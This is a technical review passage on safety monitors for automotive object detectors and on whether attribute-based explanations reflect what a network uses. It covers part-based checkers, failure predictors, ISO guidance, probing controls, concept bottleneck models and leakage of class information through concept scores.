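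| Change to the image | Person, plain model | Person, with filter | Car, plain model | Car, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Blur | 35.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

The filter lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by far more on altered ones. But the plain model's results on people look odd, because its accuracy was between 33% and 35% for all nine changes that Keser and colleagues tried, including mild ones like image compression. The model seems to give the same default answer whenever an image is unfamiliar. A better-trained plain model might have reduced the filter's advantage.

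Removing colour suits people and cars, whose colours vary, but would not suit traffic signs. Keser and colleagues expect this change to prevent bias based on skin colour.

### What label errors did to the results

Keser and colleagues first tested the check on the detector YOLOv5 with photographs from COCO, without any further training. They counted a box as a false detection if it overlapped no labelled object of its class. The check flagged 4% of the false detections of people and 12% of those of cars. Only about a fifth of the person boxes it flagged, and about a quarter to a third of the car boxes, were false detections.

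They then looked at more than 50 of the inventions the check had missed. Most were not clear inventions, because the dataset's labels were missing, inaccurate or inconsistent. For example, if a real person has no label, a correct box around that person counts as an invention, and the check is counted as missing an invention when it rightly accepts the box.

The true recall is therefore probably higher than 4%, but it may still be low. The detector had supposedly invented about 3,000 people, and the check found about 120 of them. Even if three quarters of the other 2,880 were real people without labels, recall would rise only to 14%. Label errors can also make the check look better than it is, because when it wrongly flags a real but unlabelled person, the flag counts as correct. Keser and colleagues suggest using the method to look for label errors, since an object that both the detector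 and the checker recognise should have a label.

Labels cause a different problem for detecting misplaced boxes. In both COCO and KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car, boxes cover only the visible part of an object. If a crop shows half a car, the box may be correct because a tree hides the rest, or it may be too small, and the crop alone often doesn't show which. When a tree splits the visible part of a car in two, the labels sometimes have one box and sometimes two.

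### Training the checker on the detector's mistakes

On KITTI, Keser and colleagues also fine-tuned the checker. They ran the detector SqueezeDet on about 3,700 images, labelled each of its boxes as a false positive or not, and trained the checker further on the cropped boxes. They then tested it on the other half of the dataset.

| Object | Required IoU | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
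|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.7 | 96% | 7% | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 83% | 1% | 72% | 95% |

The improvement is large, but Keser and colleagues do not report what share of pedestrian boxes were false positives, so the pedestrian result is hard to judge. If that share were 70%, raising an alarm on every box would do about as well. They also split the images at random. If both halves contain frames from the same drive, the checker may have trained on some of the same pedestrians it was tested on.

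It is also unclear whether parts still explain the alarms. The fine-tuned model still computes its answer from ten scores named "head", "wheel" and so on. But Keser and colleagues describe only labels that mark boxes as false positives, not labels for the parts in the new crops. If they used no part labels, nothing in this training ensured that the "head" score still measured heads. It could have come to measure anything that separates good boxes from bad ones, such as whether an object touches the edge of the crop.

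Some part-based explanations would still make sense. For example, a crop with a head and torso but no legs may come from a box that is too short. The published part accuracies all come from the model before fine-tuning, so a researcher could measure them again after fine-tuning to find out whether the scores kept their meaning.

The method's main limitation remains even after training on errors. Keser (2023) explains in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that a parallel checker acts only when the detector outputs a box, so it can flag objects that aren't there but can't find ones the detector missed. Keser proposed building the check into the detector itself as a next step.

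### Knowledge-guided failure prediction

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, combine the detector's own features with a separate model to predict misses. Their method, published in March 2026, works as follows:

1. The detector, YOLOv8, processes the image. The monitor takes its features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabelled pictures, turns the same image into 768 numbers.
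3. A small network merges the three scales and combines them with information from DINO.
4. Two encoders reduce the merged features and DINO's numbers to vectors of 64 numbers each.
5. The monitor computes the cosine similarity s of the two vectors and rejects the image if s is too low.

For training, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled each COCO photograph by whether YOLOv8 had found every person in it. They used (1 − s)/2 as the estimated probability of a miss, so the encoders learned to produce similar vectors for safe images and different ones for unsafe images. Training did not change YOLOv8 or DINO.

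They set the threshold at 0.843, which gave a false alarm rate of 5% on images reserved for this purpose. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost perpendicular, with s close to 0. An input that the system cannot interpret should therefore cause an alarm by default, which is sensible for a safety monitor.

On COCO test images, the monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images. The last column gives the best result among five other scores, most of which are designed to detect unusual inputs.

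| Images | No monitor | Knowledge-guided monitor | Best of five other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds of image | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The monitor raises the share by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 missed someone, without finding any additional people. A car would still need a safe way to react to the rejected images.

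The benefit is much smaller on unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both ordinary photographs and new kinds of image, but its results average 34.2% on the new kinds. The detector missed about two thirds of the people in those images, even after the monitor's selection.

The comparison on COCO also favours the new method, because four of the five other scores had no access to labels for misses. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and, for a fairer test, replaced the cosine similarity with an ordinary small network that had the same inputs and labels. This network reached 83.7%, so the angle between the vectors adds less than one percentage point. Most of the gain seems to come from learning directly from the detector's misses with both sets of features.

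Zimmermann and colleagues call such models "semantic sanity checks", but this one isn't human-readable. None of the 64 numbers has a name, and the output is a single similarity for the whole image, which doesn't show where the missed person might be or what made the image difficult. The method also avoids written attributes on purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues count this as an advantage over DECIDER, an earlier method that needs written descriptions of each class to compare with images.

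A readable version may be possible with CLIP in place of DINO, because CLIP's image vectors can be compared with phrases. This swap changed the result on COCO by less than one percentage point. One could also fit a projection from the 64 numbers to attributes such as "crowded", "dark" or "person partly hidden". Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare vectors with phrases or fit such a projection, and an explanation added afterwards might not reflect what triggered the alarm.

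### Inside the detector or beside it

The three methods differ in what they can find and in how much of an alarm a person can understand:

| | Body-part rule | Crop checker | Knowledge-guided monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The detector's features and boxes | The image inside each box | The detector's features and DINO's view of the image |
| Errors it can find | Missed people, or invented ones with the reversed rule | Invented and misplaced objects | Images with missed people |
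| What a person can read | Which part, and where | Ten part scores per box | One number per image |
| After an update of the detector | Fit the masks again | No change, unless fine-tuned on its errors | Train again |

Reading the detector's features can reveal an object that has no box. It also saves computation, because the body-part rule adds only a few operations after the detector has run. But the rule shares the detector's weaknesses and needs new masks after every update. A separate model avoids both problems but requires running a second network, though a small one is enough for single crops. Zimmermann and colleagues need a second large network for every image, which they describe as a significant burden for a system that must react in real time.

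A separate model is also not fully independent. If a pedestrian is invisible in the camera image, no model that uses the same image can help. Another sensor could, but *TRIM* notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always worth the cost in production vehicles.

The explanations also differ in meaning. "An arm but no person" describes what the detector's own features contain, while "no head, no torso, no legs" describes a second model's output on the crop. The detector may have drawn its box for different reasons.

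The knowledge-guided monitor's AUROC of 93% and the body-part rule's 70% are not directly comparable, because the detectors and the definitions of a faulty image differ. Still, the strongest results came from the two systems trained on a detector's errors, but their alarms are harder to connect to named parts. The body-part rule and the original crop checker, which learned only from labelled objects and parts, are easier to interpret, but they missed most errors unless they raised very many false alarms.

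Readable rules can also describe the conditions around an object instead of its parts. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predict a detector's misses from weather, road type, time of day, and measures such as brightness and contrast. Their method learned ten fuzzy rules from about 6,000 street photographs. Two of the rules describe conditions where the detector is unreliable, such as a clear night on a city street with very low brightness and contrast.

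They judged monitors by three measures, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also uses. Safety gain is the share of images in which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share in which it misses one, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct output.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
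|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy rules rarely interrupt the system, but they catch very few errors. About 55% of their alarms were correct, although roughly 41% of the images contained an error anyway. In a second test, which counted only dangerous failures to detect a stopped car ahead, they caught none. Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector is unreliable. That argument is weak for the first test, where errors remained in about 40% of the images. One cannot tell from a street being dark whether the detector missed a particular car on it.

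### What automotive safety standards ask for

Car makers have to argue that a system is safe, but ISO 26262, the traditional standard for electronics in cars, was not written for neural networks. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) consider its recommended methods insufficient for them. They propose a safety argument with two relevant goals: that the system prevents, detects and mitigates the faults that remain after development, which is the task of a monitor, and that the network uses the right concepts and relations, such as digits for speed limits. Attribute methods can provide evidence for both. Schwalbe's later dissertation, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), uses the body-part rule both as a test before release and as a monitor during operation.

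*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in December 2024, gives guidance on safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog.

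The document's chapter on measures during operation includes technical safety measures, collecting data from vehicles in use, and retraining. But the document does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false alarm rate for all monitors. In the introduction to the August 2024 draft, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. Each project must instead argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe.

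That guidance covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function. A learned monitor therefore needs its own safety argument, which is one reason to prefer a small model that people can inspect. The draft's annex of possible measures lists redundancy, monitoring and "interpretable latent features", meaning internal features that people can understand. The annex is informative, so a manufacturer may include attribute checks in its safety argument but does not have to.

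Salvi and colleagues give a numerical example of such an argument. In the conditions they allow, the detector misses a relevant car in about 23% of images. They assume that a car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, drives at 40 km/h and processes ten images per second, so about 0.22% of images involve a new stopped vehicle. Multiplying the two rates gives a dangerous miss in about 0.05% of images, or roughly 18 per hour. They cautiously count each one as a crash, although a crash in their scenario requires 14 misses in a row.

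Successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides a car in one will probably hide it in the next. The chance of 14 misses in a row is probably higher than the roughly one in a billion it would be if misses were independent. A safety argument therefore needs evidence of how often a monitor catches long runs of misses, and none of these experiments measured that.

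## Whether the attributes reflect what the network used

The main objection to attribute explanations is that a projection can recover an attribute from the features even if the network never uses it. A traffic-sign classifier might encode the colour of every sign in its last hidden layer but classify signs by shape and symbol alone. The projection would correctly output "red", and a person would take this as a reason for the prediction. But repainting the sign would not change the prediction.

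In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A small classifier given only the network's features could still tell past from present in new sentences about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better on a network trained on sentences in both tenses.

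Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on general text. The information could be recovered with only 61% accuracy from a network of the same type with random word vectors. Image classifiers often start from a network trained on other photographs, so they can also inherit information about attributes they don't use.

### What class-level labels do to the projection

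The objection is stronger when the projection is fitted on class-level labels, as in the traffic-sign study. This argument is based on a textbook property of regression, not a published result.

A regression that minimises squared error, with unlimited data and the freedom to fit any function, predicts the average label of all inputs that share the same features. With class-level labels, every label is a prototype. The ideal attribute vector is therefore an average of prototypes, weighted by how probable each class is:

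a(φ) = Σ_k P(class k | φ) · s_k

Here φ is the feature vector and s_k is the prototype of class k. The image affects this result only through the class probabilities. If the features identify a faded pink sign as a stop sign with certainty, its value for "red" is exactly 1.

Suppose only two classes are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If they have different values in an attribute group, the likelier class's value is selected, by 0.6 to 0.4. If they share a value, that value is selected. The selected values therefore always form the likelier class's prototype and pass the configuration check. With more than two classes, the same is true whenever one class has a probability above one half.

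An invalid combination requires at least three candidates, none of them above one half:

| Candidate sign | Probability |
|---|---|
| red, plain | 0.4 |
| grey, crossed out | 0.3 |
| blue, crossed out | 0.3 |

Red has the highest value in the colour group, at 0.4, and "crossed out" is higher than "plain", at 0.6 to 0.4. The result is "red, crossed out", which matches none of the three.

With an ideal projection, the configuration check would therefore be an indirect test for low class probability. If the network's softmax confidence were accurate, rejecting every prediction with a confidence of 50% or less would catch all the same images and more, without using attributes.

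Semantic distance would also depend only on the class probabilities, though it accounts for how much the candidates differ. If the predicted sign has a probability of 0.6 and a single rival has 0.4, the distance is 0.03 when their prototypes differ in one group, 0.07 when they differ in two and 0.10 when they differ in three. The score would be least sensitive to the most common confusions, which are between similar signs.

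A real projection is not ideal, which may be why it is useful. Because it is linear, the class scores behind it can be negative and need not add up to one, as true probabilities must. Suppose the scores add up to 0.6 for all red, plain signs, 0.5 for grey, crossed-out signs and −0.2 for blue, plain signs. Red then scores higher than grey, 0.6 to 0.5, and "crossed out" scores higher than "plain", 0.5 to 0.4, so the combination is again "red, crossed out".

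Something like this probably happened with the overtaking signs that Brunner and colleagues describe. The crossed-out signs in their dataset all end a restriction, and all are grey on white. If the table lists them all as grey, an ideal projection can never return "red, crossed out", because "crossed out" needs more than half of the probability to win, and grey would then win too. The alarm must have come from the projection not being ideal.

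That departure could be evidence of conflicting features, or a fitting error that happened to coincide with a wrong prediction. One example isn't enough to tell which, but the tests below can help. Labels for individual images would also weaken the argument, because the average label would then reflect how the attribute varies within a class.

### Random and shuffled labels

One test is to fit the same kind of projection to meaningless labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did this for models that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's features. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A model can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define "selectivity" as the accuracy on real labels minus the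 accuracy on random ones.

| Model that reads the features | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three are equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising. This supports using linear projections, although even the linear one memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The language model's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than the first layer's, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

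*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so memorising each word's label is the best strategy. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing two projections than for measuring how much information a layer contains.

For traffic signs, the equivalent is to shuffle the rows of the table, so that the warning sign for children might get the description of "speed limit 60", and then fit the projection again. If the projection predicts the shuffled attributes as accurately as the real ones, it is recognising classes and looking up their rows.

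The real table could have a modest accuracy advantage over a shuffled one even if the projection captured only the class. Confusing a 60 with an 80 makes only one group wrong in the real table but may make several wrong in a shuffled one.

Labels for individual images allow a stricter control. A tester could shuffle the colour labels among photographs of the same bird species, which keeps the link between species and colour but removes any other link between the labels and the photographs. If a projection fitted to the real labels performs better than one fitted to the shuffled labels, it must be using information about colour beyond what the species implies.

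*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on language models. Because a hidden state's position in the reasoning is already informative, the paper shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 tested classifiers did better than their shuffled versions, by an average of 26 to 28 percentage points of AUROC, so they had found more than the position.

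### Changing the image

Shuffling the labels tests the projection, but it can't show whether the network uses an attribute. Testing that requires changing one thing while keeping the rest the same.

The most direct test is to edit the image so that an attribute changes but the class doesn't. If a tester paints a stop sign blue, a projection that depends on colour should give a lower value for "red". Whether the classifier's output also changes is a separate check, which shows if colour matters to the prediction.

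The result is most informative when the prediction stays the same. If the "red" score still falls, the projection depends on something other than the class, and the network evidently did not need the colour to classify this sign. If the prediction changes to a blue sign, a fall in "red" is weak evidence that the projection does more than restate the class, because restating the class would also lower the score.

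*LINE* (2026) applies this kind of test to single units. It uses an image generator to remove one object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene intact. When the generator removed a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the unit labelled with that word fell to almost zero. This is good evidence that the labels fit those two units, but it does not show that the classifier needs the units to recognise a scene.

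Edited images can also cause errors because they look unfamiliar. Gu and Tresp recognised this possibility when they tested a classifier on greyscale photographs, so they retrained it on greyscale images. Accuracy recovered completely, so colour is not necessary for the task. But the retrained network may use different features, so this result does not show how much the original relied on colour.

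### Removing an attribute from the features

A tester can also leave the image alone and change the features. Let v be the vector that reads an attribute, scaled to length one. Subtracting the part of the features that lies along v gives

φ′ = φ − (v · φ) v

The attribute reading v · φ′ is now zero, and the rest of the network runs on φ′. If the output stays the same, this reading probably did not contribute to it.

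Anyone with access to a classifier's weights can compute the effect of removing each attribute from the last hidden layer without running the network again. If w_y and w_r are the output layer's weights for the predicted class and its rival, φ is the last hidden layer's activation vector, and v is the attribute's unit direction, the removal changes the lead of y over r by −(v · φ)(w_y − w_r) · v. When the two classes have the same weight along the direction for "red", this reading of "red" cannot have decided between them, however accurate it is.

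In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about properties of words from the internal representations of BERT, a word-predicting language model. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other directions often contain the same information. They fitted a linear classifier for the property, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

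| Property | Accuracy of reading it | Always guessing the commonest value | Word prediction after removing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the network, but removing them did not hurt its predictions, while removing part of speech clearly did. Across six properties, how well a property could be read had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing it hurt, though six points are too few for a firm conclusion.

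The table also shows why the control is necessary. Removing grammatical role took 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. Without the control, grammatical role would seem to be the most important property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found the same problem with this removal method, which did less harm than random removal in two of three cases. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove the chosen property with less damage to other information, and both passed the control each time.

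Later studies of other kinds of model also found readable features with no effect on the output. In a model that controls a robot, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removed a feature selected for how well it matched a concept, and the success rate stayed at 93%. Removing a feature that tracked the robot's movements lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model that estimates where a neutrino came from. Removing or overwriting several reliably readable quantities left the estimate unchanged, while switching off a different feature increased the error by 11 to 15 degrees.

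A removal test can also miss an attribute that the network used, because the best direction for reading the attribute from the features may differ from the direction in which the attribute moves them. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls the first the decoding direction and the second the encoding direction.

Suppose an attribute a raises only the first of two features, while lighting n raises both equally, so φ = (a + n, n). Subtracting the second feature from the first gives a without the lighting, so the direction for reading a is (1, −1). Now suppose the output is the sum of the two features, a + 2n, which depends on a. A test that changes the features along (1, −1) raises one as much as it lowers the other, so the output stays the same and the network appears to ignore the attribute. The test should instead change the features along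 (1, 0), because that is how they move when a changes.

Setting an attribute to zero can also produce features that no real image has. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) avoids this by inserting attribute values from similar inputs. It then estimates what share of the effect on the output each attribute carries, which should be almost none for inactive attributes. The method works for any model that computes its output from its attribute representations.

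### Repeating the explanation with other images

An explanation of a network should not depend much on which photographs someone used to define "chair". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using one scene classifier and two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They fitted a vector for each of 32 attributes on each dataset. The vectors worked well on images from their own dataset, with an average AUROC above 85%, but the two vectors for the same attribute were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08.

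They also used Network Dissection to label 123 units of the classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of the units got very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For the class "hockey arena", a simple explanation method listed grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other.

The large angle between the two reading directions doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the attribute in more than one way. In the lighting example, the best reading direction is (1, −1) if the lighting varies, and (1, 0) works just as well if it doesn't, so two datasets can give different vectors for the same representation. But an explanation built on such a vector still changes with the dataset, and a person who sees only one version can't notice. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend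 choosing images that resemble the network's training data.

They also found that attributes were often harder to learn than the classes they were used to explain, which is another reason for doubt. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, recognising these should be easier than recognising bathrooms. They scored attributes and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 8% for Broden's attributes and 38% for the scene classes. On birds, it was 2% for attributes and 66% for species. The five main attributes in one explanation of "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all of them were harder to recognise than the bathroom.

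This comparison favours the classes, because the whole network was trained to recognise them, while each attribute had only a linear classifier trained on existing features. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the network identifies the objects first and infers the room from them. It may recognise the room from its overall appearance, and the prediction of a toilet may be a by-product.

### Making the prediction pass through the attributes

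The main way to address these doubts is to build the network so that it computes its prediction only from the attributes. If the output layer receives no other input, no one has to test whether it uses them.

In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele inserted such a layer into an already trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They selected 70 relevant parts and materials, such as wheels, windows and skin, trained a linear layer to predict them from the network's features, and retrained the later layers to work from these predictions. The new layer replaced up to 4,096 channels, and the network recovered its original performance. A person can read the inputs to the later layers, but the computation in those layers is still too complicated to follow easily.

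In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) made the later part readable as well. Their model uses the 102 attributes of the scene dataset to rate how beautiful a landscape is. It combines the attributes into small groups, because a road may count differently in a forest than in a town. A group's value is the weighted geometric mean of its attributes' scores, which works like a soft "and". If "road" scores 0.9, "trees" scores 0.4 and both have a weight of one half, the group's value is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If either score were 0, the group's value would be 0. The model did slightly worse than an ordinary network on test images from its own dataset and about equally well on photographs from Flickr.

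Concept bottleneck models apply the idea to a complete classifier, in which one part, g, predicts the attributes and another, f, predicts the class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them. The table gives the share of birds assigned to the wrong species and the typical error in grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | How it works | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
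| Independent | f learns from the true attributes | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | f learns from the attributes that a finished g predicts | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | g and f learn together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | no attributes | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Joint training minimises the class error plus λ times the attribute errors, so with a small λ the model can predict the attributes poorly with little penalty. The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same ten attributes to assign the grade. On birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

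Training the network to predict the attributes also made them more accurate. Linear projections from an ordinary network got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A check added to an existing classifier therefore relies on less accurate attributes than a bottleneck model does.

Koh and colleagues also estimated how much a model's predictions improve when a person corrects its attributes, for example by noting that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray. They simulated these corrections by replacing predicted attributes with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten attributes lowered the error on x-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models improved the most, because their f, the part that predicts the outcome from the attributes, had learned from recorded attributes.

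In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing the predicted attributes with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model's scores no longer matched the attributes they were named after, so f could not use the correct values properly.

The bottleneck also reduced errors caused by misleading backgrounds, though many remained. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the species wrong and the joint model 48%. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears on many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with one.

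Comparing a bottleneck model's attributes with its predicted class is a weak sanity check. The model predicts the class from the attributes, so a misread attribute tends to produce a class that fits it. Looking for impossible combinations of attributes can still work, and so can using the bottleneck model to check another network's predictions, as the crop checker for object detectors does.

Training such a model requires attribute labels and usually a new network. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions two lines of work that relax these requirements. Post-hoc versions, introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2023, add an attribute layer to an already trained network. Label-free versions, such as one by Oikarinen and colleagues from the same year, use other models to generate the attributes. A post-hoc version trains a new output layer on the attributes,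 so its explanations describe that layer's predictions and may not apply to the original classifier, even when the two make the same prediction.

### How attribute scores carry hidden information

A bottleneck guarantees that the prediction depends on the attribute scores, but those scores may also carry extra information about the class, which is called leakage.

Suppose a model must distinguish "speed limit 60" signs from "speed limit 80" signs and has no attribute for the number. Both signs are round, red and not crossed out, so the attributes should allow only a guess. But the attribute network might give "red" a score of 0.98 for every 60 and 0.93 for every 80. The output part can then classify every sign correctly by learning the rule "60 if red is above 0.95". The explanation would be that the sign is a 60 because it is red. If a person corrected the red score to 1 for every sign,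 the model would also classify every 80 as a 60.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of leakage in knee x-ray models trained with only one of the ten attributes. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single attribute gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the attribute. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a model with all ten. Their single score must have contained much more information than the attribute it was named after.

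Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels affected each attribute score. Pixels across the whole bird affected the score for "wing pattern", and the leg hardly stood out for "leg colour". This happened even with independent training, which suggests that the models infer attributes from the species. They caution that the methods for highlighting pixels may be unsuitable here.

Joint training can clearly encourage a model to encode extra information in the attribute scores, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained a network to predict two attributes of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained no 4s or 5s, so both attributes were always false. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the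 two scores, and was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This works because a score also reflects how close an image comes to having the attribute. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a 9 will tend to score higher on "is a 4", even if both scores are far below one half. The 69% is therefore not evidence that the attributes were relevant to the task.

Mahinpei and colleagues went further and replaced the attributes with random ones. Each randomly divided the space of possible images into a "yes" side and a "no" side. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

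| Random attributes | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

The predicted scores always did better than the values they were supposed to predict, and the gap grew with the number of attributes. As in the experiments with random words in vision-language models, high accuracy in a model with many attributes is weak evidence that the attributes mean anything.

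Leakage gets worse when an important attribute is missing. In an artificial dataset, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent attributes were present. Knowing only two of them allows 75% accuracy, because the third determines the class whenever the two disagree. A joint model with scores for only two attributes still got over 90%, and either score predicted the missing attribute with an AUROC of about 75%.

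Adding a third, unnamed score for the model to fill did not reliably capture the missing attribute, and the two named scores still contained information about it. Forcing the attributes to be uncorrelated did not prevent this leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy and often raises it. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, a model that had to predict "male" stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

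The simplest measure in use takes the information that a predicted score c gives about the class y, subtracts what the true attribute c* gives, and divides by the total uncertainty about the class:

leakage = max(0, [I(c; y) − I(c*; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit when there are equally many 60s and 80s. The true attribute "red" gives no information about which sign it is, but the scores of 0.98 and 0.93 give the full bit, so the leakage is at its maximum of 1.

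*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced this score together with one for information that attributes carry about each other. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the score for the class and adds a test of purity, which asks whether each true attribute has one clearly best match among the predicted ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both leakage scores for four types of model, though from only one training run each:

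| Model | Leakage about the class | Leakage about other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Suppose two classes are equally common and an attribute doesn't help separate them. A leakage of 0.05 would let someone guess the class correctly from the attribute's score 63% of the time instead of 50%. This gain is small for one attribute, but it can add up over dozens.

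The energy-based model's near-zero leakage score is misleading. This model predicts the class from the image instead of from the attributes, so it can be accurate without hidden information in the attributes, and the attributes explain its predictions less than they do in any of the other models. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model predicts the class from the attributes.

The formula can also miss leakage. It measures one attribute at a time, so it doesn't detect information that appears only when two scores are combined. And if a score predicts its attribute poorly, the information it lost can cancel out the information it leaked.

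*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids the second problem by defining leakage as the information the graded scores give about the class beyond what the yes-or-no values give. In the speed-limit example, this is again 1 bit. But such quantities are difficult to estimate from data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their own measure depended on the classifier used to estimate it, and they validated it mainly on artificial data.

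### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, which can carry hidden information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), graded scores gave high accuracy on artificial datasets whose attributes were unrelated to the class. After rounding, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with unrelated attributes.

But rounding also treats a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99, which hides uncertainty that matters for a sanity check. To keep some of that uncertainty, the same study applies Monte-Carlo Dropout to the attribute network, rounds the scores in every run, and averages the results. This restored accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about the attributes matters, without bringing back the leakage.

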